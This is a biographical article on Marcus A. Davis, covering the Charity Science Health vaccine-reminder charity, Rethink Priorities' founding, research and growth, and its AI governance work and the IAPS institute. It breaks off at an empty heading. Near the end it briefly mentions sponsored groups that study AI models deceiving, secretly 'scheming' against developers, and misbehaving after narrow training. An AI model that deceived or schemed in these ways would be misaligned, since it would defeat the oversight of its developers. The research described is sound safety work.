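# Marcus A. Davis: from Charity Science to Rethink Priorities

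## Before Rethink Priorities: local organizing and a vaccination charity

Marcus A. Davis is an American charity founder and research manager. In January 2018 he and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities, an organization that studies how charitable money and effort can do the most good. They led it together until 2024, and Davis has been its only chief executive since. Before Rethink Priorities, he ran a volunteer group in Chicago and helped build a charity that texts parents in India when their babies are due for a vaccine.

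Both jobs came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most with given resources. In a short profile on the movement's website, Davis wrote that he spent much of his early twenties in groups that met to discuss science and rationality, among biologists, philosophers, doctors and physicists. The groups sharpened his thinking, he wrote, but hardly anyone proposed doing something about the world's problems. He then came across GiveWell when he read *Practical Ethics* by Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people in rich countries owe a good deal to the very poor.

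GiveWell recommends global health charities based on their cost-effectiveness, the amount of good they do per dollar. It usually expresses this as a multiple of "cash", so a program rated at 10x cash does ten times as much good per dollar as giving the dollar to a poor household. Such comparisons are easiest within a single cause area, the movement's term for a broad field such as global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risk. Davis's reaction was "obviously, I should work on this." He holds that anyone who can help others while giving up very little is morally obliged to do so, and he had worked out in his mid-twenties that even his own family, in a run-down Chicago flat, was in the 80th to 90th percentile of world income.

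Davis started by volunteering. According to a staff biography that Rethink Priorities posted in December 2019, he ran the local group Effective Altruism Chicago and worked with Rethink Charity on outreach to local EA groups around the world. Rethink Charity supported such groups through its Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN). The biography gives no years, but it places both roles before his time at the vaccination charity, which dates from July 2016. Both roles therefore began by mid-2016 and may have overlapped with the internship that started his career.

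That internship was at Charity Science, a Canadian group of charities under an umbrella body, the Charity Science Foundation. It is easy to confuse with Rethink Charity, a separate organization that Wildeford had co-founded. The two had people in common. Wildeford sat on the board of Charity Science's vaccination charity, David Moss (later a senior researcher at Rethink Priorities) had worked for Charity Science, and Davis worked for both organizations.

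### Choosing the charity

Davis interned at the Charity Science Foundation in the summer of 2015. In *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, the transcript of a 2020 conference session, he recalled that he was not confident the internship would lead to a career. It led to a job helping to start Charity Entrepreneurship, which looks for promising charity ideas and helps people launch them, and from there to Charity Science Health. The session's organizers introduced him as a co-founder of both, but GiveWell (2019) names Joey and Katherine Savoie as the founders of Charity Science Health and does not mention Davis. His own account, that he was an intern who was offered a job helping to start something, is probably the most accurate.

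The team spent six months on research, working mainly from GiveWell's list of charities it wished existed. It wrote up the idea it chose in Charity Entrepreneurship's *SMS Reminders for Immunizations*, which rates the plan "high" on cost-effectiveness, evidence, ease of testing, flexibility and logistics. The one "medium" was for scalability, since other groups were moving into phone-based health work. The reasoning was roughly that vaccines are already among the cheapest ways to save a child's life. Many places have enough vaccine, but children miss doses because their parents don't know or forget when the next one is due, and a text message to remind them costs almost nothing.

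The write-up put the cost of a text at between a tenth of a cent and six cents, and the team planned to send three per immunization. It assumed the texts would lead 4% of parents to get their child a dose the child would otherwise have missed. On those figures, the texts would cost between 7.5 cents and $4.50 per additional immunization. This leaves out the cost of finding the parents' phone numbers, which the team admitted it did not know and which turned out to be the main difficulty.

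According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Joey Savoie, July 20, 2016* (2016), the charity chose India because it was fairly stable, had plenty of mobile phones and possible partner organizations, and provided free vaccines. The charity recorded a phone number and a child's date of birth, worked out the vaccination schedule from the date, and texted that number a week before each appointment and again the day before.

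According to Rethink Priorities, Davis led the cost-effectiveness analyses, oversaw everything technical, and helped manage partnerships. GiveWell's *Charity Science* (2016) records that the charity was estimating about $2,000 per life saved when GiveWell decided to back it, while GiveWell's rough figure was $5,000 to $10,000. By the time GiveWell published its reasoning in November 2016, the charity's estimate had risen to about $4,500. There is no record of how much of the first estimate was Davis's work. He said in 2020 that he could have done better at the analysis he tried at Charity Science, and that he should have spent more time there learning R, a programming language for statistics.

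### What a text message does

The charity launched in August 2016 as Charity Science: Health. Its announcement relied on four randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which randomly assign people to receive a treatment or not in order to isolate its effect. Reminders had raised vaccination rates by 8.7 to 17.6 percentage points in these trials. The team also disclosed two pilot trials that had found no statistically significant effect, but said they were too small to be conclusive and that the full studies might still find a positive one.

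GiveWell's *SMS Reminders for Vaccination* (2017) reviews this evidence trial by trial. In urban Nigeria, 69.0% of children whose parents got texts made the third vaccination visit, compared with 60.3% of the others, though the researchers did not report whether that gap was statistically significant. In Kenya the figures for the 14-week visit were 96% and 83%, and in Zimbabwe 95% and 75%. In Burkina Faso they were 73.3% and 55.7% for a visit at two months, the source of the 17.6 figure. All four trials recruited parents already in contact with a clinic, who are more likely to act on a reminder. None followed the children up to the measles vaccine at nine months.

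A larger trial of text reminders in rural Kenya, published in 2017, recruited families at home and found no effect. It had little room to find one on the early doses, because 98% of the children whose parents got no texts received the third dose anyway. At twelve months, 86% of the children whose parents got texts were fully immunized, compared with 82% of those whose parents did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

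Charity Entrepreneurship had independently spotted another weakness. The positive Kenyan trial and the Zimbabwean one counted vaccinations only a few weeks after the due date, but in poorer countries the typical third dose is given about six weeks late. Some of the children the reminders seemed to help would have been vaccinated eventually anyway. Vaccinating those children earlier has some value, but much less than vaccinating children who would otherwise have missed the dose entirely.

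Later estimates were lower. In 2019, after Davis had left, Charity Science Health pooled nine trials and found a gain of 7.4 points in full immunization, which fell to 3.2 after it used its own judgment to discount the reported effects. Both figures come from the 80,000 Hours interview *Varsha Venugopal on using gossip to help vaccinate every child in India*. Venugopal co-founded the charity's successor.

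The current estimate is in GiveWell's *Short Message Service (SMS) Reminders to Increase Infant Vaccination* (2024). GiveWell pooled 16 trials and found that reminders raised vaccination by 19% in relative terms, which it converts into 34% fewer unvaccinated children. It then cuts that effect by 45%, mostly because the studies are weak and journals tend to publish positive results, and takes off 20% of the remainder because programs usually do worse outside a trial. That leaves 15% fewer unvaccinated children (0.34 × 0.55 × 0.80). The discounts are judgment calls, but they are reasonable because a single doubtful trial, in which parents also got phone calls, had raised the average considerably.

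The number of children helped by a 15% cut in the unvaccinated depends on how many are unvaccinated to begin with. In GiveWell's Nigerian example, 65% of children would get vaccinated anyway, which leaves 3,500 out of 10,000, and 15% of those is 525. In India a smaller share, about 4 million of 22 million children a year, miss part of the full set of vaccines, according to Mulago's *Suvita*, a funder's profile of the successor charity last updated in April 2026. The same 15% cut would then reach about 270 in 10,000. For the Indian program itself, GiveWell's *Suvita* (2024) assumes an increase of 2 percentage points.

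| Estimate | What it counts | Extra children per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four trials cited at launch, 2016 (Charity Science: Health) | Vaccination at one early visit, by about four months of age | 870 to 1,760 |
| Nine trials pooled, 2019 (80,000 Hours) | Full immunization | 740 |
| The same nine trials after discounts (80,000 Hours) | Full immunization | 320 |
| Sixteen trials after discounts, Nigerian example, 2024 (GiveWell) | A mix, mostly full immunization or the third dose | 525 |
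| Assumption for the Indian program, 2023 (GiveWell) | Vaccination rate in general | 200 |

The drop from the first row to the second is partly because the rows measure different things. Getting a baby to one appointment at 14 weeks is easier than getting them to every appointment up to nine months or later. GiveWell's mixture is also imperfect, because the earlier doses account for more of the benefit in its model, while most of the trials measured the later ones. Still, the discounted figures are all far below the launch figures, and the 4% that Davis's team used in its first cost calculation has held up much better than the trial results in its announcement.

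### GiveWell's grants, and why they stopped

GiveWell was interested from the start, since it wanted more charities to recommend. In November 2016 the foundation Good Ventures gave Charity Science Health $200,000 as part of GiveWell's program for seeding such charities. GiveWell noted that the team had limited experience in the field and that some of the trials were small or had appeared in minor journals. It estimated a 15% chance that the charity would become one of its top recommendations by late 2019.

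The team spent its first year trying to find phone numbers. It considered buying lists, placing staff in hospitals, and working through Indian nonprofits, survey firms or state governments, but had not settled on any when the second grant arrived in July 2017. GiveWell's *Charity Science Health* (2017) gives a budget of $357,543, including about $158,000 for acquiring numbers, which was more than the amount for staff. The target was around 100,000 numbers by July 2018. The charity also wanted to run its own trial, which would need at least 50,000 numbers to detect a difference of 3 to 5 points.

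The charity's hardest period came after Davis left to start a research organization with Wildeford. The trial never happened under GiveWell's funding. By March 2019 only five hospitals had agreed to enroll patients, and door-to-door surveyors were supplying most of the numbers. When the charity phoned to check, it could confirm only about 70% of even the best door-to-door data. Each valid entry cost 60 to 70 cents. In 2017 the charity had expected a total cost of 25 to 50 cents per person, with only a small chance of exceeding 60 cents.

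GiveWell ended its support in May 2019. It rated the program about seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers, but charities it already recommended could absorb tens of millions of dollars at around that rate, with far better evidence behind them. Supporting New Incentives, a Nigerian vaccination charity, through the end of its trial was costing more than $10 million, and GiveWell saw no reason to fund something similar here. It also had not seen "standout operational success", and the Savoies, who had been part of the case for the first grants, had moved on to Charity Entrepreneurship.

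In July 2019 GiveWell recommended an exit grant of $214,425, paid by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, to keep the charity running until May 2020. The charity had asked for $343,158, which would also have covered most of the cost of partnerships it was negotiating with three Indian states. GiveWell turned down the larger request with some misgivings. Maharashtra's health department already collected mothers' phone numbers, and the charity thought it could enroll people there for about 16 cents each. The misgivings now look justified, because four years later GiveWell paid for a program in Maharashtra that used the same arrangement.

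### Suvita

It paid a different charity, Suvita, which Venugopal and Fiona Conlon had founded in 2019 through Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation program. Charity Science Health merged into Suvita in 2020. Leo's *Suvita*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, describes the merger as combining the two charities' methods. Suvita had been recruiting "immunization ambassadors", well-connected locals who volunteer to spread the word about vaccination, and Charity Science Health contributed the text messages.

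In April 2023 GiveWell granted Suvita $3,305,079 over three years. About $2 million of it was for expanding the reminders from seven districts of Maharashtra to all 36. GiveWell estimated the cost there at about 40 cents per child, because the state's database supplies the phone numbers, against $1.71 in Bihar, where staff have to digitize paper birth records. At those prices even a 2-point gain looked worthwhile, and GiveWell estimated that the whole grant was 23 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

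The expansion went ahead. Telerivet, which carries Suvita's messages, reports in *How Suvita scaled SMS vaccination reminders from 6 districts to 36* that Suvita has enrolled 6 million caregivers and 4 million pregnant women, along with 15,000 ambassadors. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, says Suvita has delivered 73.6 million reminders and reaches the caregivers of 1.5% of the children born worldwide each year. Suvita's funders include GiveWell and the Mulago Foundation, which has given $1 million since 2021.

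Davis writes in his profile that Suvita has sent 40 million reminders, reaches about 1% of the world's newborns, and is "likely saving hundreds of lives each year". The reminder count was right in late 2024, when Giving What We Can's *A Visit to Suvita in India* (2024) reported 40.6 million, but it is now well out of date. His figure for newborns is lower than the 1.5% in the same article.

The third claim has weaker support. GiveWell expected the Maharashtra reminders to prevent about 460 deaths of children under five over the three years of the grant, or about 150 a year. It also credits the program with almost as much benefit from preventing deaths later in life. If those deaths are given the same weight, the total is nearly 300 a year, and Bihar and the ambassadors would add more. So "hundreds" is defensible if it includes deaths prevented later in life, but it is probably too high for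 infants alone.

All of these figures are model outputs. Suvita has estimated that it enabled 84,000 children to become fully vaccinated while reaching over 4 million families. That is 2.1% of the families reached, or about what one gets by multiplying enrollment by the assumed 2 percentage points. Nobody has yet measured the effect of Suvita's own messages on vaccination, and Mulago says it does not know whether Suvita's approach has an impact. In the trial in Haryana, India, that inspired Suvita's design, full vaccination rose from about 40% to 62% where local influencers took part, but the trial found no effect from text messages. Suvita has since held back its expansion while it tests whether it can reliably find the right influencers.

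There may also be less left to gain in India than there was in 2016. The Wire reported international estimates for 2025 that about 700,000 Indian children had received no vaccines, down from 1.6 million in the previous year's report. There may be more to gain in Nigeria, where GiveWell estimates that an unvaccinated child has a nearly 3% risk of dying from a vaccine-preventable cause before age five, about seven times the figure it used for Maharashtra. In April 2024 another charity came out of the same incubation program to send reminders in Nigeria, starting in Kogi state. GiveWell's *Notify Health* (2025), which explains a $160,000 grant to the charity, notes that the charity's work builds on Suvita's approach.

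## Founding Rethink Priorities and leading it with Peter Wildeford

Davis left Charity Science to do research. While helping to build the vaccination charity, he and his colleagues had found many open questions that mattered to anyone choosing a cause area or trying to make progress within one. He recalled in Effective Altruism's *Q&A with Marcus Davis* that the idea of starting an organization to answer some of them grew on him.

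Davis compared founding an organization with other careers he might plausibly follow, using a large spreadsheet. For each one he estimated what he would earn and how much good he would do. He also estimated what an employer would do if it didn't hire him and, for jobs he would take mainly to give away the salary, roughly where his money would go. Founding an organization came out well, partly because he had no training in biology or biochemistry. He thought someone who did might be better off going into one of those fields. He declined to say whether others in the movement should start organizations.

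### The founding rules

Rethink Priorities began in January 2018 as a project of Rethink Charity, with Davis working full-time and Wildeford, a data scientist in Chicago, part-time. In their announcement, Wildeford and Davis set out rules that mostly guard against spending years on research nobody uses. They would break their work into "minimal publishing units" and try to reach a first publication about a month after starting research, so that readers could correct them early. They would pick questions they could make progress on, and they preferred new findings to summaries of old ones. They would also look for opportunities the movement had neglected instead of ranking the known ones, since they doubted they could convince people which cause ranked first.

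Davis and Wildeford gave themselves a six-month test phase and promised to shut Rethink Priorities down completely if they could see no impact within the first year.

They applied that test themselves. Davis said in 2020 that the two had started out unsure whether they could do anything useful, and had then decided that they could. According to Rethink Priorities' *Our plans for 2019* (2018), they brought in David Moss from within Rethink Charity and then hired seven researchers, for a team of ten by the end of the first year. The first formal survey of the organization's impact came out in November 2019, about ten months after the deadline, so the founders relied largely on their own judgment when they decided to carry on.

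The first agenda had three parts: learning to estimate cost-effectiveness where the evidence is thin, studying ways to help animals, and helping LEAN and a sister project find out what makes the EA movement grow. Work on animals soon took up most of the time, about 80% by late 2019. Davis argued for this focus because few people worked on the subject. He pointed out that even Open Philanthropy had only three staff working on animals full-time.

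### What it costs to develop a vaccine

The founders' first project was a series of essays on whether developing a new vaccine is a good use of money. They chose the question as a "sandbox" because it was unsettled but had plenty of data and academic work they could check themselves against. They had no plans to make or fund a vaccine.

Wildeford and Davis (2018), in *What is the cost-effectiveness of developing a vaccine?*, measured results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A vaccine does no good until people receive it, so they counted the cost of distributing it as well as the cost of inventing it:

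cost per DALY prevented = (research and development cost + roll-out cost) ÷ (DALYs the disease causes × share of them the vaccine prevents)

They collected figures for seven vaccines. Smallpox and measles were historical cases, rotavirus and HPV vaccines had recently reached the market, and HIV, malaria and Ebola vaccines were still in development. They put ranges instead of single numbers into Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain quantities, and took a 90% interval from each model. Their main scenario was vaccinating 60% of the relevant population of sub-Saharan Africa and counting 20 years of benefits. They left Ebola out of the main results because they had too little information about it.

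| Vaccine | Research and development cost | Cost per DALY, roll-out only | Cost per DALY, research included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | $5.58 million | $4.30–$66 | $4.40–$67 |
| Measles | $38.3 million | $8–$320 | $9–$320 |
| Rotavirus | $1.14 billion | $6–$59 | $10–$64 |
| Malaria | $605 million | $21–$49 | $23–$52 |
| HIV | $24.5 billion | $85–$550 | $210–$690 |
| HPV | Unknown | $240–$1,300 | $370–$1,600 |
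| "Typical" vaccine | $460 million–$1.9 billion | $12–$6,700 | $18–$7,000 |

Research adds only a few dollars per DALY to the cost of the malaria vaccine because the expense is spread over so many children. For an HIV vaccine, research costs more than double the low end of the range. Eradicating a disease is cheaper still where it can be done. The estimate for smallpox was $0.44 to $5.80 per DALY. For comparison, Wildeford and Davis cited an academic estimate of $27 per DALY for insecticide-treated bednets. They concluded that the malaria vaccine was the only one then under development that might compete with the best existing options in global health.

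Even the malaria figure assumes a better vaccine than the one that existed in 2018, which further research might produce. Trials at the time suggested that the existing vaccine was about 39% effective, which gives a cost of about $58 per DALY, above the top of the published interval. At 75%, closer to other licensed vaccines, the cost falls to about $30. Assuming a better vaccine is reasonable in a study of vaccine development, but the interval would mislead anyone deciding whether to buy the existing one. The founders were open about this sort of problem. They listed eleven assumptions behind their models and calculated that the cost for malaria could range from $0.30 per DALY with optimistic choices throughout to $3,500 with pessimistic ones.

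The experience left both founders suspicious of such estimates, including their own. In *What did we take away from our work on vaccines?*, they wrote that a misplaced parenthesis would change a result sixfold, and a forgotten consideration would then move it by a factor of 20 in the other direction. Wildeford and Davis argued that dividing an estimate by ten, as analysts often do to make it conservative, is not enough, because they had made errors of this size in a field with unusually good data.

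Their remedy was to estimate each number in four ways: with the Guesstimate model, a simpler spreadsheet, the academic literature and their own intuition. When the results disagreed, they looked for the reason. They caught typing errors by comparing the two models, and found considerations they had missed by reading the literature. Working as a pair also helped, because when one was tired of chasing an error, the other would insist on continuing. None of this protects against a mistake that everyone in a field shares, and the literature is least helpful on neglected questions, where Rethink Priorities meant to work.

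They had also expected vaccine development to be an obvious "hit", a rare success that makes up for many failed grants, but it turned out to be merely "okay". Another early study, summarized in Rethink Priorities' staff profile *Marcus A. Davis*, also had a less favorable result than expected. The advocacy group Animal Equality had found in a field study that showing people videos about farm animals changed their beliefs and diets. Rethink Priorities estimated that the videos cost $310 for each year of a pig's life spared, with a 90% interval of $46 to $1,100. That was less cost-effective than good programs for humans, even for someone who cares about pigs and people equally.

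### Putting numbers on invertebrate sentience

The largest early project Davis worked on was a study of which invertebrates are sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pain and pleasure. More than 99.9% of animals are invertebrates, according to Rethink Priorities, yet they received less than 1% of what the EA movement spent on animals. The project ran from May 2018 to June 2019. The core team was Davis, Wildeford, the philosopher Jason Schukraft, and Daniela Waldhorn, who had a background in social psychology and animal advocacy.

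The team chose 18 groups of organisms and searched the scientific literature on each for 53 features that might indicate sentience. Some were anatomical, such as nerve cells that detect damage. Others were behavioral, such as putting up with a harmful stimulus to get something desirable, reacting differently when given painkillers, and using tools. The team included plants and single-celled organisms to see how often the same features turn up in organisms that hardly anyone believes are sentient.

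In the comparison, Davis was most surprised to find that almost everything on the list could be conditioned to some extent, including single-celled organisms and the lower half of a mouse with a severed spine. This made him less impressed by simple learning in general, and he largely ignored it in his estimates. Drug responses, tool use and long-lasting changes in behavior raised his estimates for octopuses, ants, bees, cockroaches and fruit flies.

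Davis and Wildeford then wanted to publish probabilities, but Waldhorn and Schukraft were against it. They compromised by waiting several months and then publishing an unofficial opinion piece in which each of the four argued separately. Davis gave probability ranges, and Waldhorn sorted the same organisms into verbal categories.

| Organism | Davis's range for the probability of sentience | Waldhorn's category |
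|---|---|---|
| Cows | 60–95% | Very probably yes |
| Chickens | 50–90% | Very probably yes |
| Octopuses | 30–90% | Very probably yes |
| Crabs, crayfish | 5–60% | Probably yes |
| Fruit flies | 5–50% | Probably yes |
| Honey bees | 2–50% | Probably yes |
| Ants, spiders, cockroaches | 2–50% | Possibly yes |
| Earthworms | 0.001–20% | Probably no |
| Sea hares (a kind of sea slug) | 0.001–5% | Possibly no |
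| Moon jellyfish, the roundworm *C. elegans* | 0 to under 1% | Probably no |

Wildeford raised his estimate for fruit flies from 10% to 30%, lowered the one for jellyfish from 5% to under 3%, and kept the one for sea hares at 5%. He reconstructed the earlier figures from memory because he had not written down his views before the project.

The table shows a disagreement that the verbal categories alone would have hidden. Waldhorn thought bees and fruit flies were probably sentient, while Davis did not go above 50% for either, although all four had worked from the same evidence. This supports Wildeford's argument that numbers make disagreements more precise. Davis's main reason for publishing was to show readers how the research had affected his own beliefs. He warned that putting his point estimates straight into a cost-effectiveness calculation was "probably foolhardy", and he thought the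 order of the animals was more informative than the figures.

Waldhorn thought the science was too immature to produce any informative number. Schukraft objected first that the scores would have little practical use. A real program would help insects in general, not one genus of fly, and even a reliable probability would have to be combined with some idea of how much an insect's experience matters compared with a bird's. He also expected people to quote the numbers without the caveats, and he worried that biologists would be reluctant to work with an unknown group that published guesses.

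Schukraft was right to worry about the caveats. Davis had advised against extending his estimates to animals outside the 18 groups, which did not include land snails. Yet at the 2020 Q&A he put the chance that a snail is sentient at around 5%, without giving a range, and argued that nobody would accept a one in 20 chance of setting a human on fire. He may have had grounds for the figure, since his colleagues had been studying farmed snails by then. The argument also doesn't need much precision, because people would give up very little by not boiling snails alive.

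### The 2019 impact survey

The founders had promised to check whether anyone used their research. *Rethink Priorities Impact Survey* (Dullaghan, 2019) reported the first attempt. It was a self-assessment, since Neil Dullaghan was one of the new researchers and Davis contributed to the write-up. The survey went to 110 funders and senior decision-makers, and 47 answered.

Most of those who answered, 34 people, had heard of the research on invertebrates, and the same number had heard of the EA Survey, Rethink Priorities' regular poll of people in the movement. Twenty-seven said that something Rethink Priorities had published had changed their beliefs. They were 57% of respondents but a quarter of the people contacted, and those who ignored the survey had probably read less. Dullaghan had also included climate change as a decoy topic, on which Rethink Priorities had no research, and five people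 said they had heard of such research.

Changes in action were harder to find. Respondents credited the research with influencing seven donations, 13 decisions about what to study, and 22 other changes that they did not specify or wanted kept private. None reported hiring anyone or starting a charity because of it. The work on corporate campaigns, in which advocates press companies to treat animals better, accounted for ten of the changes, more than any other topic. The work on invertebrate sentience had changed the beliefs of 13 people, but 22 said it had not changed what they did.

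Davis accepted most of this when he discussed the survey in 2020. He noted that grantmakers and heads of organizations are unlikely to change careers over a research report. His main reply was that much research changes little, but every so often a piece has a "really massive impact". He admitted that the 2019 work included nothing of the kind he most wanted, such as an idea for a new charity that could absorb $2 million a year.

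Others doubted that the big successes would come. When Rethink Priorities took questions online in December 2019, a reader who had worked in animal advocacy argued that charities usually reached the same conclusions before researchers did. For example, they had largely stopped handing out vegan leaflets before researchers showed that leaflets did little. The reader thought the money spent on EA animal research would almost certainly have done more good if it had gone to direct advocacy. A staff member replied that the same research done sooner could have ended the leafleting sooner, and that a few years without many big successes proved little.

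That is a fair reply, but a research group could give it after any disappointing year, and it fits poorly with a promise to close after such a year. A target Rethink Priorities set for 2019 would have been a better test. The group had aimed for at least four funders, each granting $50,000 or more that year, to cite its research as a factor in their decisions. The survey could not show whether the group had succeeded, because it did not establish how large the seven donations were.

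### From two people to more than sixty

Rethink Priorities raised money faster than it could show impact. Its budget for 2019 was $447,000, of which it spent about $400,000. In its impact and strategy update of late 2019, Davis and Wildeford announced that they would leave Rethink Charity and set up their own tax-exempt US charity, a process they expected to take another six to twelve months. Sharing a legal entity and operations staff had made sense when Rethink Priorities had two or three people, but it now made up a growing share of Rethink Charity's staff and budget, and separating would make donations easier to handle.

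In December 2019 Wildeford still had a day job in data science. He said he spent about four hours a day on it and another four on EA work, which his employer's flexible hours allowed. Rethink Priorities had raised half the salary it needed to employ him full-time in 2020 and 2021. Davis was losing time to administration, and in 2020 he said that hiring Abraham Rowe as director of operations was "like gold" because it freed him to work on fundraising strategy.

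Davis and Wildeford's titles changed as the staff grew. Both were "lead researcher" in 2018 and still held that title in December 2019. By mid-2020 Davis was co-executive director, and by July 2023 they were co-CEOs. Rethink Priorities had ten staff in mid-2020 and 16 by the time of Davis's annual review, *Rethink Priorities 2020 Impact and 2021 Strategy*.

Wildeford (2023) gives the clearest account of how he and Davis divided the work in *AMA*, a public question session. Wildeford oversaw AI, surveys and data analysis, and "existential security", which means preventing catastrophes that could end humanity or ruin its future. Davis presumably oversaw the remaining areas, animal welfare and global health.

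Rethink Priorities spent about $6.8 million on its core programs in 2022, roughly 17 times its total spending in 2019. Wildeford estimated that one more year of a researcher's time cost about $174,000: $87,000 in salary, $28,000 in taxes, benefits and other costs, $31,000 in operations and $28,000 in management. In 2019 the organization had spent only about $50,000 per full-time position, partly because one of its two leaders was earning his living elsewhere.

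Growth also gave funders more say over the research. Davis had said in 2020 that he would not take on much less valuable projects just because someone would pay for them, and that he wanted a wider range of donors than Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. Three years later, Wildeford conceded that Rethink Priorities, like nearly any organization, had to "follow the money" because so many of its grants were restricted to particular uses. He thought this had some benefit as an outside check on the founders' priorities, but worried that it led the organization to focus on some areas more than their likely impact justified. He also could not say how much grantmaking the research had influenced. He gave several good reasons why this is hard to count, including that advice against a grant can be as valuable as advice in favor, and said that an estimate was in progress.

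The joint leadership ended in 2024, when Rethink Priorities, which had more than 60 staff around the world, announced that Davis was now its only CEO. It attributed the change to opportunities for future growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. Wildeford stayed on to work on AI projects and remained chief advisory executive of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsored. He said the move let him concentrate on the areas where he felt "best suited to have an impact". This fits his writing from a year earlier, when he called AI an urgent and large threat even compared with other risks to humanity's survival, and put three AI policy groups at the top of his list of places to donate.

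## How Rethink Priorities came to work on AI

For its first three years, Rethink Priorities did little work on AI. It did some work on longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is among the most important things people can do now, and spent much of 2019 studying the risk of nuclear war in a project led by Luisa Rodriguez. In *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, Davis explained why the organization had chosen nuclear weapons over AI. He and Wildeford were drawn to "the type of quantitative work that fits well in this domain", and they liked to build models where good data existed, as they had with vaccines. The transcript's editors added in a note that nuclear risk is rich in data, while AI risk is more speculative.

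Davis was talking about method and did not say that AI mattered less than nuclear war. There is less data on nuclear war than on vaccines, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons. But researchers can at least count warheads and model the smoke from burning cities, whereas in 2020 people who worried about AI were mostly worried about systems that did not exist yet.

### Open Philanthropy pays for AI research

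In July 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities a $612,185 contract to study AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. The foundation said the research might help it plan its own grants on AI policy. Having an interested reader from the start must have appealed to founders who worried about producing research nobody used.

The program was small at first. Rethink Priorities' staff list of November 2021 includes two researchers on AI governance, Michael Aird, who also worked on nuclear war, and Linch Zhang, who also worked on forecasting. According to the same list, the two chief executives had divided the organization so that Wildeford oversaw global health, surveys, research on the EA movement, and longtermism, which included AI, while Davis oversaw animal welfare and operations.

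In March 2022, Open Philanthropy granted $2,728,319 over two years to expand the research. That is about $1.4 million a year, more than three times what all of Rethink Priorities spent in 2019. Open Philanthropy later added $154,801 for work on security features built into computer chips.

By June 2023 the AI Governance and Strategy team had 11 staff, with Aird as one of its leaders. It aimed to reduce catastrophic risks from AI by giving decision-makers concrete recommendations and by helping the young field of AI governance find and train people. It had recently narrowed its work to four subjects:

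- **Computing power.** Erich Grunewald was studying how far US export controls limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including how many China could make itself or smuggle in. Onni Aarne was looking at whether mechanisms in the chips could block dangerous uses, or let developers prove claims about their systems.
- **China.** Oliver Guest was studying the prospects for agreements on AI safety between countries, and for unofficial diplomacy between the US and China.
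- **AI companies.** Zoe Williams, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien were drafting safety measures for the leading developers. Each measure came in a cheap version for immediate use and costlier versions for when the risks grew.
- **US regulation.** Ashwin Acharya, Bill Anderson-Samways and Patrick Levermore were advising think tanks and other groups that already had access to policymakers.

Some of this work was quantitative, which suited the founders. Grunewald's question partly required counting chips, and Levermore had compared forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI experts with what had happened since. But most of it was policy analysis, often unpublished, and relied more on judgment and contacts than on models. The data still fell short of Davis's 2020 standard. A better explanation for the change is that a large funder wanted the work and that Wildeford, who oversaw it, had come to see AI as an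 unusually urgent threat.

The team was also moving from long research projects to short reports and briefings. Governments had become much more interested in AI since late 2022, and slow strategic studies were going out of date before anyone could use them. The staff therefore put more effort into governments and somewhat less into companies, and began to promote particular proposals as well as compare them. An organization doing this kind of work needs its own name and its own contacts in Washington.

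### From team to institute

Within months, the team was named the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced the launch. The institute's mission, which closely matched the team's, was to reduce the risks from the most advanced AI systems through research with concrete recommendations, and to strengthen the field. According to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*, Wildeford, a co-founder, later moved from chief advisory executive to chief strategy officer, while Marron took over running the institute.

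Open Philanthropy now funded the institute by name. In January 2024 it gave the institute $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs, and in April another $828,049. Together with the earlier contract and the two grants for AI governance, that makes about $7.2 million. That total excludes the institute's share of a further $2.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities in 2024 for programs ranging from animal welfare to surveys. The AI governance work grew quickly, but with money from one of the funders Davis had hoped to depend on less.

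IAPS was legally part of Rethink Priorities, which acted as its fiscal sponsor and handled its accounts and administration. In late 2025 Rethink Priorities said that IAPS would become fully independent in 2026. Both organizations thought they could achieve more apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. Preparing for the split had put extra demands on Rethink Priorities' operations staff.

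The split had not happened by April 2026, when IAPS still described itself as fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities and accountable to its board of directors. It is unclear whether the two have separated since.

When Rethink Priorities announced the split, it was also planning a new AI Strategy team. A reader asked why it would start another AI team just after separating from one. Rethink Priorities replied that IAPS worked mainly on Washington-centered AI policy, which left plenty of other useful work. It thought it might be better placed than others to help new groups get started and to explore new research questions about very powerful AI.

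The plans did not stick to that division of labor, though it was a reasonable one. In *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025), Rethink Priorities gave the new team the job of researching "AI governance, policy, and strategy" for funders and governments, among others. IAPS could have described its own work in almost the same words. The advertisement for a team leader, published a few months later, emphasized finding neglected opportunities and incubating new projects, which was closer to the answer the reader got.

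### Sponsoring other groups

Rethink Priorities already had some experience helping new AI groups through its Special Projects program, which sells fiscal sponsorship and related services. In 2025 the program supported nine young organizations, most of them concerned with catastrophic risks. They included IAPS and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and for "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Truthful AI, directed by Owain Evans, studies dishonesty in language models and how training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely. The program also sponsored the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which works on AI and the law, and the new Centre for AI Security and Access, which looks for ways to share AI around the world without making it less secure.

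These groups choose and carry out their own research, so the credit for Apollo's findings on deception belongs to Apollo. Rethink Priorities provides administrative support. Evans said that when Truthful AI left its previous sponsor, the program let it hire quickly, pay competitive salaries and keep his visa in order. Without the program, he thought, he would have spent considerable time setting up a legal structure or finding another sponsor, if that was possible at all. Vista's co-director credited the program with hiring the institute's director of program strategy. Both wrote their testimonials for their sponsor's annual appeal, but the services they describe are specific and easy to believe.

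The sponsored groups pay fees that cover the program's costs, so it can grow without competing with research on animals or global health for donations. Rethink Priorities planned to take on more groups in 2026, mainly ones working on AI risk.

### The Digital Consciousness Model

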